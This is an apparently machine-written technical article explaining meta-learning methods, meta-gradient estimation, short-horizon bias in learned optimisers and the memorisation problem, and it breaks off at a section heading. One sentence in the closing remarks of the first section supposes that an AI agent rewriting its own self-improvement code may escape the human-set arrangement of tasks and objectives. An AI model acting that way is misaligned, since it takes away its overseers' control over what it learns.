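# Meta-learning as a model of optimisers that tune their own improvement procedure, and what fast-adaptation tests measure

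## Learning to learn as two nested loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which training produces a learning procedure rather than the solution to a single problem. In an ordinary project, engineers choose the learning procedure by hand, including the network's shape, the rule for updating its weights and the step size. They apply it from scratch to one body of data, and the predictions improve with more data while the procedure stays the same. Meta-learning improves the procedure as well, using the results of many separate attempts at learning. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes two algorithms, one inside the other. The inner loop learns a single task, such as telling cats from dogs. The outer loop changes how the inner loop learns so that the resulting models do better on a further measure, called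 the outer objective, such as accuracy on new data or speed of learning.

### One episode

In "5-way 1-shot" classification, a system receives one labelled example (a "shot") of each of five classes. The examples might be photographs of a lion, a guitar, a bus, a jellyfish and a bookcase. The system then has to sort new photographs into the same five classes, and random guessing would get one in five right. This is a complete task, because it has its own data and its own measure of success.

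*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) describes a training method built from such exercises, called episodes. For each episode, the program draws a few classes, a few labelled images of each (the support set) and a further batch of images from the same classes. The network labels the batch with only the support set as a reference, and its mistakes determine how its weights change. The next episode uses other classes. The method follows the principle that "test and train conditions must match", so a system that will have to learn from one example should practise doing so during training.

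The task distribution is the set of tasks the program can draw, with the probability of each. For their experiments, Vinyals and colleagues assembled miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. They used 80 classes for training and kept 20 for testing. Any five of the 80 make a training task, which gives about 24 million combinations. Any five of the other 20 make a held-out task, which the outer loop never trains on and which is used only to test what that loop produced. Practice and test are therefore separated both within each task, where the images to classify differ from the labelled examples, and across tasks, where the test classes differ from the training classes.

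A held-out task of this kind is new only in the categories it uses. The system was never trained on pictures of jellyfish, for example, but it was trained on millions of problems with five options, one photograph per option and the same style of picture. Vinyals and colleagues say that their model will stop working when the test tasks differ greatly from the training tasks.

### The general form

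Let φ stand for whatever the outer loop may change (the meta-parameters), and θ for the weights that the inner loop adjusts on one task. Running the inner loop on task i, with φ in place, yields adapted weights θᵢ′(φ). The outer loop then looks for

φ that minimises E[ Lᵢ(θᵢ′(φ)) ], with task i drawn from the task distribution.

Here Lᵢ is the loss, or error, on data from task i that the inner loop did not learn from, and E is the average over tasks, each weighted by its probability. The objective is to find the meta-parameters that give the lowest expected error after the inner loop has finished.

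Textbook versions often replace θᵢ′ with the best possible weights for the task. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these ideal weights are theoretical; in practice the outer loop scores the weights that a short, imperfect inner loop produces. The φ it finds therefore suits that inner loop, with its particular number of examples and steps. Hospedales and colleagues also note that the inner loop depends on φ but cannot change it while running.

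What counts as meta-learning is partly a matter of convention. Under an older definition by Sebastian Thrun, which Hospedales and colleagues quote, performance on a family of tasks only has to improve with the number of tasks seen. Ordinary pretraining, where a network trains on one large problem and then continues on a smaller one, can meet that definition. Current usage is stricter and requires an explicit outer objective that measures how well the system learns.

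### MAML, step by step

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the simplest case, known as MAML. Its inner loop is plain gradient descent, which moves the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. The outer loop controls only the starting weights, φ. With one inner step, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Fill φ with random numbers.
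2. Draw a batch of tasks.
3. On each task, measure the loss of the starting weights on K labelled examples and take one step downhill: θᵢ′ = φ − α∇Lᵢ(φ). This is the inner update, and α is its step size.
4. Draw fresh examples from the same task and measure the loss of the adapted weights on them, Lᵢ(θᵢ′).
5. Add up these losses over the batch and move the starting weights so as to reduce the sum: φ ← φ − β∇Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′). This is the outer update, with its own step size β, and the gradient is with respect to φ.
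6. Throw the adapted weights away and go back to step 2.

Step 5 computes the loss at the adapted weights but updates the starting weights. A model with one weight and two tasks shows the effect. Task A has loss ½θ², lowest at 0. Task B has loss 4.5(θ − 10)², lowest at 10 and curving nine times as sharply. Pretraining on both together settles at 9, near B's optimum, because errors on B raise the loss more. MAML with α = 0.1 settles at 1, near A's optimum, because one inner step on B covers nine-tenths of the distance to its optimum from any starting point, while one step on A covers only a tenth. The MAML start has a much higher combined loss than the pretrained one before any adaptation (365 against 45), but a much lower one after one step on each task (about 4 against 33).

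Finn and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network. Each task was to reproduce a sine wave of unknown height and phase from a few points. A network pretrained on all the waves had been trained on contradictory outputs for the same input, and it could not adapt to five points without overfitting. The MAML network could, and even when every point lay in one half of the input range, it recovered the shape of the wave in the other half. It also kept improving with further steps, although it had been trained to perform well after only one.

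Because step 5 differentiates through step 3, MAML needs second derivatives, which take extra computation. Finn and colleagues tested a shortcut that leaves them out. On 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet it scored 48.1%, against 48.7% for the full method, a difference well within the margin of error, and the network computation ran about a third faster. They suggest that networks of this type are close to linear over short distances, so the missing terms are small. This may not hold elsewhere. In the toy case, the shortcut would settle at 5 instead of 1.

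MAML misclassified more than half the photographs, scoring 48.7%, but it did better than matching networks (43.6%) and fine-tuning a conventionally trained network (28.9%). On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, it scored 98.7%. Finn and colleagues speculated that if the internal representation already suits many tasks, small changes, mainly to the top layer, may be enough to adapt to a new one. Later experiments on image tasks largely supported this.

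### Starting points, update rules and memories

An outer loop can learn the starting weights for an inner loop, and this idea has since been applied to language models. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps learning while it reads. In the inner loop, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) and takes gradient steps to improve its predictions, which stores the content of the text in its weights. The outer loop runs those steps on every training sequence, as would happen at test time, and adjusts the initial weights to lower the loss measured along the way. To isolate the outer loop's effect, the researchers tested a toy network with no other memory. Learning while reading barely helped when the network started from conventionally trained weights, but with meta-learned weights it performed almost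 as well as a network with full attention, the standard mechanism by which a language model looks back over everything it has read. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the method kept its advantage up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it ran 2.7 times faster than full attention.

An outer loop can also learn the update rule that the inner loop uses. Gradient descent computes the next weights as θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ), where f is the loss on the task. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written term −α∇f(θₜ) with the output of a second network g, called a learned optimiser: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g(∇f(θₜ), φ), where φ is now the set of weights of g. This network is small and recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next, and the same network updates every weight in the model being trained.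 The outer loop trains φ so that the inner loop reaches low loss.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimiser on a tiny network that learned to read handwritten digits, in runs of 100 steps. It beat the standard hand-designed rules on that problem, and still beat them over 200 steps, with twice as many hidden units, and with an extra layer. But it failed when they changed the network's activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its input, from a sigmoid to the now more common ReLU. Standard optimisers routinely handle that change. The researchers had cited a theorem that, for combinatorial problems, no algorithm beats random search on average over all of them. An improved optimiser has to be specialised to some kind of problem, but theirs fit its training problems too closely.

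Learned optimisers now generalise much further beyond their training tasks than they did ten years ago. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained one in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor, using four image tasks with pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. It stayed stable while training a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, a problem about a million times larger, and was competitive with well-tuned AdamW, a standard hand-designed rule. An earlier system, VeLO, took 4,000 months of computing time on Google's TPU chips to train and did not generalise beyond about 600 million parameters. Part of the gain came from having Celo2's outer loop learn only the direction of the update, while the user chooses the step size by trying several. Long runs have also become less of an obstacle. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*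 (2026) was trained on runs of 160 steps and worked on held-out language tasks over 100,000 steps.

In both of these kinds of inheritance the inner loop changes weights, but it can also learn without changing them. In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the outer loop trains a recurrent network to learn through its internal state. The network is a reinforcement-learning agent, which acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its inputs include its last action, the reward that followed and a flag marking the end of an episode. The agent plays several episodes in one environment, and its internal state carries over between them, resetting only when a new environment begins. The outer loop is a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm that slowly adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the whole series of episodes, so the agent can benefit from exploring in an early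 episode if this raises its rewards in later ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, and whatever the agent learns about a new environment exists only in its activations.

In one test the agent had to find the best of several slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, it averaged 6.7 wins, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method proven optimal for a slightly different setting. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 wins against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, and it performed as well as the original, so its memory could hold a better learning procedure than the one the outer loop had found. In randomly generated mazes, successful runs took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, though the agent occasionally forgot where the target was and explored again.

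Large language models are the best-known example of learning without weight changes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a few worked examples of a task in its input, typically between 10 and 100, and asked it to complete a new case. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They called this in-context learning and defined it as the inner loop of meta-learning, with pretraining on text as the outer loop. GPT-3 matches the two-loop description less closely than RL² does, because nobody drew its training tasks from a stated distribution. Stretches of text happen to contain small repeated tasks, and the outer objective was to predict the next token.

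That looseness makes it hard to say what the inner loop does. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), the procedure running in the activations can have a different learning rate or different built-in preferences from the one that trained the weights, and a problem that appears for the first time in the inner loop may already have been covered thoroughly in the outer one. Hoppmann and Scholz still consider it difficult to judge whether the abilities of large models amount to genuine meta-learning.

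### From tuning to self-reference

Researchers were using one optimiser to tune another before the practice was called meta-learning. In the late 1970s Mercer and Sampson used a second search procedure to find good settings for a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by variation and selection. Jürgen Schmidhuber went further in his 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, and he saw no reason to stop at the first meta-level. He conceded that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the day were too weak to make one likely. Around 1990 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learning the rule by which a network changes its connections, and Cotter and Conwell showed that a recurrent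 network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour over time. In 2001 Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a learning network by gradient descent, an approach that Andrychowicz and colleagues later scaled up. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues built a more modest version of Schmidhuber's stack of levels in *Gradient Descent* (2019), using gradient descent to tune its own step size, then the step size of that tuning, and so on. The top-level setting mattered less as they added levels.

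Someone still had to choose that setting. In MAML, the learned optimisers and RL², people outside the loops also chose the task distribution and the outer objective, and φ stayed fixed whenever the finished system learned a new task. An AI agent that rewrites its own self-improvement code may not keep to that arrangement, so it is unclear how far the two-loop picture fits systems that improve themselves. It is also unclear what most of the scores above show about a system's ability to learn kinds of task that nobody prepared it for, because they measure quick learning on new tasks from a distribution it had trained on.

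## How the outer loop scores a learning procedure, and over how many steps

MAML's outer loop scores a model after one inner step, so it differentiates through only one update. A learned optimiser trains a network for thousands of steps, so its outer loop needs a rule that turns the run into a single score and a way to find out how changing φ would alter that score.

### Differentiating through the inner loop

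The direct way is to record every inner step, treat the whole run as one long formula (the "unrolled" inner loop) and apply the chain rule backwards from the loss to φ. The result is a meta-gradient, which gives the direction in which to change φ. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked it out for the simplest case, gradient descent whose only meta-parameter is its step size α. After T steps the derivative of the loss with respect to α is

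−g_T · Σᵢ (I − αH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − αH_{i+1}) gᵢ, with i running from 0 to T − 1.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the task loss at step i, I is the identity matrix, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives at step j, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The step size scales the move at every step i, and the product of brackets accounts for how all the later steps change the effect of that move.

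That product can shrink or grow exponentially. For example, suppose a single weight with loss ½w² starts at w = 1 and is trained for 100 steps. With a step size of 1.9, every bracket equals −0.9 and the meta-gradient is about 0.00000008, too small to be useful. Raising the step size to 2.1 makes every bracket −1.1 and the meta-gradient about 17 billion. Metz and colleagues also saw exponential growth in practice, across a variety of settings.

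Huge gradients are a symptom of a jagged outer loss. In one of the researchers' toy problems, the loss has two valleys, and the momentum setting determines which one the run ends in. As the number of steps grows, the plot of final loss against momentum develops near-vertical cliffs. Real networks behave similarly. The researchers trained a small one for 40 steps with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 and the same random numbers each time. The runs were similar at first but produced drastically different networks.

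The amount of computation used to be a further obstacle, because the chain rule needs every intermediate state. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) largely removed this obstacle with an algorithm that stores a few states and reruns parts of the training to recover the others. It gives exact meta-gradients for models with billions of parameters over thousands of steps. On standard training routines, these meta-gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They became useful only after the researchers modified the routine so that small changes in its settings had smoothly varying effects. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) similarly recommends differentiating through a repeated process when each step damps small disturbances, and using black-box estimates otherwise.

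A compromise that needs less computation is to cut the run into short windows and differentiate within each one. This keeps the products short, but it leaves out φ's effect on the weights at the start of each window. Metz and colleagues tested this by using an outer loop to tune Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier over 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. With short windows, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the results worse. The summed short-window gradients were anti-correlated with the true gradient, so they tended to point the wrong way.

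### Estimating the gradient from perturbed runs

Evolution strategies avoid differentiation. The program adds a small random perturbation ε to φ, runs the inner loop, subtracts the same perturbation, runs it again and compares the losses. With N such pairs, and perturbations of variance σ², the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2σ²N) Σᵢ εᵢ [L(φ + εᵢ) − L(φ − εᵢ)].

The update moves φ in the direction of perturbations that lower the loss and away from those that raise it. On average, this gives the gradient of a smoothed outer loss, in which each point takes the average value of its neighbourhood, so narrow cliffs matter much less. The method needs only the value of the loss, so it works for scores that have no useful derivative, such as the percentage of correct answers.

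Evolution strategies give noisy estimates because each pair tests only one direction. Metz and colleagues estimated the gradient of the smoothed loss both by differentiation and by evolution strategies, then combined the estimates, weighting each by its reliability. The variance of the differentiated estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies early in outer training, but about twenty orders of magnitude higher later. Using the combined estimate and gradually lengthening the runs from 50 to 10,000 steps, they obtained an optimiser that trained small image classifiers faster in wall-clock time than well-tuned Adam.

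Evolution strategies still allow only one update of φ per complete run. Splitting the run into windows allows more frequent updates but brings back the old bias. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduces a correction, Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), that takes a few extra lines of code.

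1. Start N pairs of copies of the inner run from the same weights, and give each pair a running total ξ, set to zero.
2. For the next window of K steps, draw a fresh perturbation ε for each pair. Run one copy with φ + ε and the other with φ − ε.
3. Add ε to the pair's running total ξ.
4. Multiply the difference between the two copies' losses in this window by ξ, average over the pairs, divide by 2σ² and use the result to update φ.
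5. Let every copy keep its own weights, and go back to step 2.

Summed over the windows t of a run, the estimator is

ĝ = (1 / 2σ²N) Σᵢ Σₜ ξₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ [Lₜ⁺⁽ⁱ⁾ − Lₜ⁻⁽ⁱ⁾], where ξₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = ε₁⁽ⁱ⁾ + … + εₜ⁽ⁱ⁾,

and Lₜ⁺ and Lₜ⁻ are the losses of the two copies in window t.

The running total matters because every earlier perturbation affects the weights, and therefore the loss in later windows. Suppose the loss in the third window changes by −2ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₃. The meta-parameters are the same in all three windows, so raising φ by one unit changes this loss by −2 − 1 + 1 = −2, and φ should go up. Multiplying the loss change by the sum of the perturbations gives −2 on average. Ordinary evolution strategies applied to the third window would multiply by ε₃ alone, which gives +1 on average and moves φ down.

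Vicol and colleagues proved that PES is unbiased (its errors average out to zero) for the smoothed loss, and also for the original loss if that is quadratic. In one test, they used it to tune the learning-rate schedule of a digit classifier over 5,000 steps, in windows of 10 or 100 steps. PES found the right region, while windowed evolution strategies settled in a worse one. PES also produced learned optimisers that performed better, with less variation between attempts, using windows of only four steps in runs of 1,000.

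Two sources of error remain. The first is that the program updates φ between windows, so the copies carry weights produced by older versions of φ. This mismatch stays small only if the outer steps are small. The second is random error, which can grow with the number of windows. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) introduces an estimator that keeps one perturbation fixed for the whole inner run, which makes the variance independent of the number of windows. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) analyses a general class of unbiased estimators of this kind and identifies the one with the least variance, which also reuses its noise.

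All of these methods estimate the gradient of whatever score the outer loop uses. If the score covers 2,000 steps, PES can follow influences across all 2,000, but it gives no information about step 20,000.

### Why a short horizon favours small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied what happens when the horizon is much shorter than the runs in which people will use the result. They began with a model that they could solve exactly, the noisy quadratic. The loss is a bowl with curvature hᵢ in direction i. At every step the optimiser receives the gradient of a slightly displaced bowl, much as a network's gradient depends on which examples happen to be in the current batch. The displacement in direction i has variance σᵢ². If Aᵢ is the expected squared distance from the optimum in that direction, one step of plain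 gradient descent with step size α changes it to

(1 − αhᵢ)² Aᵢ + (αhᵢσᵢ)².

The first term is progress, which is slow where the curvature is low. The second is noise added by the step, which grows with the square of the step size and matters most where the curvature is high. The expected loss is ½ Σ hᵢAᵢ, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the step size.

Two directions are enough to show the conflict. Direction 1 has curvature 1, gradient noise of variance 1 and a starting squared distance of 0.03, so it starts near its minimum. Direction 2 has curvature 0.01, no noise and a starting squared distance of 100. The loss starts at 0.515, nearly all of it from direction 2.

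| Step size | Loss after 10 steps (direction 1 + direction 2) | Loss after 1,000 steps (direction 1 + direction 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.509 (0.014 + 0.495) | 0.197 (0.013 + 0.184) |
| 0.5 | 0.619 (0.167 + 0.452) | 0.167 (0.167 + 0.000) |

After ten steps with the larger step size, the loss is higher than at the start. Noise has pushed the parameters away from the optimum along direction 1, and the added loss outweighs the faster progress along direction 2. An outer loop with a horizon of ten steps would therefore select the smaller step size, 0.05. The ranking reverses at step 43, and by step 1,000 the larger step size has reached the optimum along direction 2, while the smaller one has covered well under half of the distance.

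With the larger step size, the loss cannot fall below 0.167, and after about 1,180 steps the smaller one overtakes it again. Using both works best. Taking 950 steps at 0.5 and then 50 at 0.05 brings the loss down to 0.014, less than a tenth of what either achieves alone in 1,000 steps. The loss in direction 1 stays high for most of that run, but the small steps at the end remove it. A ten-step score would include that high loss but miss the later benefit of the large steps.

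Wu and colleagues compared schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions. A greedy schedule, which picks the learning rate and momentum that minimise the loss after the next step, ended at an expected loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best fixed setting. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 ended at 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate.

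The bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues proved that for gradient descent without momentum, the greedy choice is optimal if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. Earlier work had shown the same for quadratics without noise. Neural network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature. Better preconditioning, which evens out the curvature, or larger batches, which reduce the noise, might make short horizons safer, though the researchers left open whether existing methods could do either well enough.

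They then tested real networks. In one experiment, an outer loop tuned a digit classifier's initial learning rate and how fast it decayed, with horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The tuned decay exponent differed by more than a factor of 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. When the researchers ran the 100-step schedule for 20,000 steps, the learning rate fell far too early, and the final training loss was more than a thousand times higher than with the schedule tuned for the full length. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network was still severely undertrained.

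In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead. It quickly cut the rate to very small values, whatever the starting point, and training progressed very slowly. Wu and colleagues then tried to remove the noise by using a single batch of examples for all five steps, and the outer loop chose learning rates so large that training became unstable. With a short horizon, the outer loop therefore selects whatever works best within those few steps under the test conditions, whether the learning rate is small or large.

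Poor optimisation in the outer loop does not explain these failures, because Wu and colleagues deliberately gave theirs exact gradients and ample computing time. A weaker outer loop might have stopped by chance at a learning rate that worked well later in training, and improving it would have moved it away from that rate. Wu and colleagues also expected the bias to affect learned optimisers that have no explicit learning rate, since an update rule can implicitly contain a decay schedule.

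A short horizon suits few-shot learning. If a system will only ever take five steps on five examples, the outer loop should score it after five steps. MAML's short inner loop is therefore not a mistake in itself, but a score from a short run doesn't reliably predict performance over a long one.

### Average loss or final loss

However long the horizon, researchers must also choose how to combine the losses from its steps. Many add or average them. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017) describes the sum as the area under the curve of loss over time. Every step counts equally, so an optimiser that reaches a low loss early benefits at each later step. The alternative is to count only the final loss.

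In the two-direction example, average loss and final loss can favour different step sizes. Over the same 60 steps, the step size of 0.05 has the better average loss (0.498 against 0.540), while 0.5 has the better final loss (0.441 against 0.484). The larger step size finishes ahead, but its average includes the earlier steps when it was behind. Averaging thus shortens the effective horizon, because early losses enter the score directly and a better end point improves the score only over the steps that remain.

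Scoring only the final loss also has drawbacks. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found that it produced optimisers that reached lower losses than average-loss scoring would have allowed, but the loss could plateau or even rise partway through a run. Someone who stopped such a run early would get a poor model. Final loss is also harder to use with windows, because only the last window contains the score. In the PES paper, Vicol and colleagues therefore score each window on the change in loss. These changes add up to the final loss, so PES can still update φ after every window.

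In practice, scoring by average loss can work well despite its bias. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 this way, and on a 50,000-step image task it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. But the two systems differ in many ways besides the score, so the comparison does not isolate the score's effect.

The data used for scoring also matter. When Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues scored their optimiser on the examples that the inner loop was learning from, it reduced the error on those examples quickly but did poorly on new ones. When they scored it on separate examples, the resulting optimiser was also fast and reached a lower error on new data.

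### Training on the later stages of a run

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to lengthen the horizon without the compute that full-length runs require. It starts from an imbalance in how researchers usually train learned optimisers. Each inner run begins with random weights and lasts for a randomly chosen number of steps, typically between 100 and 2,000, with shorter runs more likely. Under the usual formula, every run includes the first 100 steps, half end before step 450, and fewer than a quarter reach step 1,000. The early steps also give the clearest signal, because the optimiser's errors have had little time to accumulate. The outer loop therefore soon learns to handle the beginning of a run but keeps training on it, with little training on the later stages, where runs tend to stall or diverge.

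Their method, ELO, changes where runs begin. After each run, the program finds the step with the lowest loss and saves the complete state from that step in a resume buffer. The next run starts from the saved state with a probability of 0.8 and from random weights otherwise. Resumed runs can be saved and resumed again, so the optimiser trains far beyond 2,000 steps. Raising the resume probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the latest step reached in training from 5,153 to 91,221. The buffer also stores the accumulated perturbations that PES needs, and Huang and colleagues show that the estimates remain unbiased under the same assumptions as before.

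On its own the buffer made training unstable, because an optimiser that could not yet manage easy steps had to deal with hard ones. ELO therefore adds an expert, a hand-designed optimiser that leads at first and gradually hands over. At each inner step, both optimisers propose an update from the same weights. The program moves to a weighted average of the two proposals, in which the learned optimiser's share w rises from 0 at the start of outer training to 1 at the end. The score shifts in the same way:

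outer loss = (1 − w) × imitation loss + w × task loss.

The imitation loss separately measures how far the learned update differs from the expert's in direction and in size. Direction mattered more, and weights of 0.7 for direction and 0.3 for size worked best. By the end of training, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimiser can outperform the expert.

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2, using the same kind of tiny image tasks for outer training, and compared the result with AdamW and Muon. Muon is a newer hand-designed optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of its update across directions. It also served as the expert for Celo2. On GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, each trained for somewhat under 20,000 steps, the ELO version reached the lowest validation loss of all the optimisers. On a GPT-3 model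 with 1.3 billion parameters, Muon did best, though the ELO version still clearly improved on the original Celo2. The ELO version beat AdamW on every task. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a vision transformer trained with it reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the original Celo2 and 74.0% for AdamW. Outer training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, a quarter longer than for the original Celo2.

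The wins over Muon need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues chose which expert to use by results on the 30-million-parameter model, and the resume probability by results on the 124-million-parameter model, although they tuned that probability mainly with a simpler learned optimiser. Muon won on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the only language model that played no part in these choices. They also say that their optimisers transfer to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones.

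It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the longer horizon. In separate tests of the parts, again with the simpler optimiser, expert guidance alone substantially improved language-model training. Adding the buffer improved it further, and the buffer's advantage grew later in the run, when a longer horizon should help.

The search for the best resume probability shows how a shorter test can mislead. A probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss on small ImageNet pictures over 10,000 steps, while higher values did better on the 124-million-parameter language model over 19,074 steps. The tests differ in more than length, so the horizon may not fully explain the result. If the researchers had relied only on the image test, which takes less compute, they would have chosen the setting that trains the optimiser least on long runs.

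An outer loop that scores early speed can thus select a learning procedure that is worse in the long run, even as its score improves. More accurate meta-gradients only make it select the wrong procedure more reliably. Someone has to run the candidates for longer, or start some runs late as ELO does, to find out whether their learning curves cross.

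## Which training tasks make a learned procedure transfer

A longer horizon makes the outer score better reflect how people will use a learning procedure, but the score is still an average over the training tasks. A good average may not carry over to other tasks. For example, the learned optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues failed with a new activation function. Transfer depends partly on the training tasks and partly on how much freedom the learned procedure has to fit them.

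### Tasks as the unit of sample size

A model that fits ten examples perfectly may still get the eleventh wrong, and the usual remedy is more examples. In the outer loop, each example is a whole task. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses this kind of learning. Baxter's learner must choose a hypothesis space H, the set of candidate solutions it will search on every later task. For example, H might be all the classifiers that use one particular set of visual features. A small H makes learning quick because there are fewer candidates to rule out, but it is useless if it contains no good solution.

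The learner sees n tasks, drawn independently from the task distribution, with m examples of each. For each task, take the lowest error that any member of H achieves on the examples, and call the average of these errors êr(H). Let er(H) be the corresponding average over the whole task distribution, with true errors in place of errors on the examples. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

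er(H) ≤ êr(H) + ε, for every H the learner could have chosen.

If a hypothesis space H contains good solutions to enough training tasks, it probably contains good solutions to most new tasks from the same distribution. This requires many training tasks as well as many examples of each, because adding examples of a task gives a better picture of that task but not of the distribution.

Baxter derived rough estimates of how many tasks and examples a neural network needs to learn features that tasks can share. The number of tasks needed grows in proportion to b, a measure of how complex the possible feature sets are. With n tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows as a + b/n, where a is the number that would be enough if the right features were already known. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, then ignoring constants, a single task needs 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 200, though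 the features are not yet reliable for new tasks. With 10,000 tasks, each needs 101, and the learner can reuse the features on a new task with about 100 examples.

The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same distribution, and only on average. If êr(H) + ε is 0.05, up to one new task in ten may still have no solution in H with an error below 0.5. The theorem also assumes independent draws, but the 24 million training tasks in miniImageNet all reuse the same 80 classes, so they count as far fewer than 24 million independent tasks. The constants are also very loose. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 130,000 tasks even when there is only one H to choose from. It is therefore more useful for identifying which factors matter than for deciding how many tasks to collect. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Baxter describes an earlier experiment in which a measure of visual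 similarity, trained on 400 Japanese characters, worked on 2,600 others.

### Memorising the tasks

Baxter's learner picks a separate solution for each task. A neural network may instead find one function that solves all the training tasks, in which case training doesn't teach it to learn from a new task's examples. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) named this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. In one of their experiments, each task concerned a single object, such as a particular chair. The network received a few pictures of the object, each labelled with its angle of rotation, and had to give the angle in a new picture. Each object had its own zero position, which only the examples revealed. But there were just 50 training objects, so a network could memorise their zero positions, recognise the object in the new picture and ignore the examples. This method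 works well in training but cannot work on a new object, because the network has not memorised its zero position.

This differs from ordinary overfitting because the network still handles new pictures of the training objects and fails only on new tasks. The paper formally defines memorisation as complete when the prediction carries no information about the task's examples, given the new input and the meta-parameters.

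Yin and colleagues found that networks that memorised had lower training error than those that used the examples. The outer objective therefore favoured the wrong solution, and a lower outer loss was a sign that a network had memorised.

Few-shot image tests usually avoid the problem by shuffling which class gets which label in each episode, so a lion may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next. No fixed function can then solve every task. Without shuffling, even a very large number of tasks does not help. If 80 classes are divided evenly among five permanent labels, choosing one class per label gives about a million different tasks, but one ordinary classifier can solve them all.

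When Yin and colleagues fixed the labels in this way, MAML scored 7.8% on Omniglot characters with 20 classes and one example of each, where guessing would give 5%. On miniImageNet, with five classes and one example of each, it scored 26.3%, against 20% for guessing. A simple check for the fault is to measure accuracy on the training tasks before the inner loop has run. This should be at chance with shuffled labels, but it was high in the memorising networks.

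Shuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, with each patient as a task and the medical history as the examples. Nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random, so the system may learn to rely on the symptoms and on details that identify the training patients, while ignoring the history. For such cases they add a penalty to the outer loss:

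outer loss = prediction loss + β × KL(q(φ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The program treats each shared weight as a random quantity with a mean and a spread, and q(φ) is the distribution of these weights. The KL term penalises q(φ) for differing from a fixed standard distribution, which limits how much information the weights can hold about particular training tasks. The penalty applies only to weights that the inner loop does not change, so the network can still store what it learns from the examples. If β is too small, the network still memorises, and if β is too large, the network cannot store enough to do the task at all.

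At a good setting, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 83.3% on Omniglot and from 26.3% to 43.6% on miniImageNet. In the rotation experiment, MAML's squared error on new objects fell from 5.39 to 2.26. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, helped much less when applied to another meta-learning method in the same experiment.

### Recognising a task or learning it

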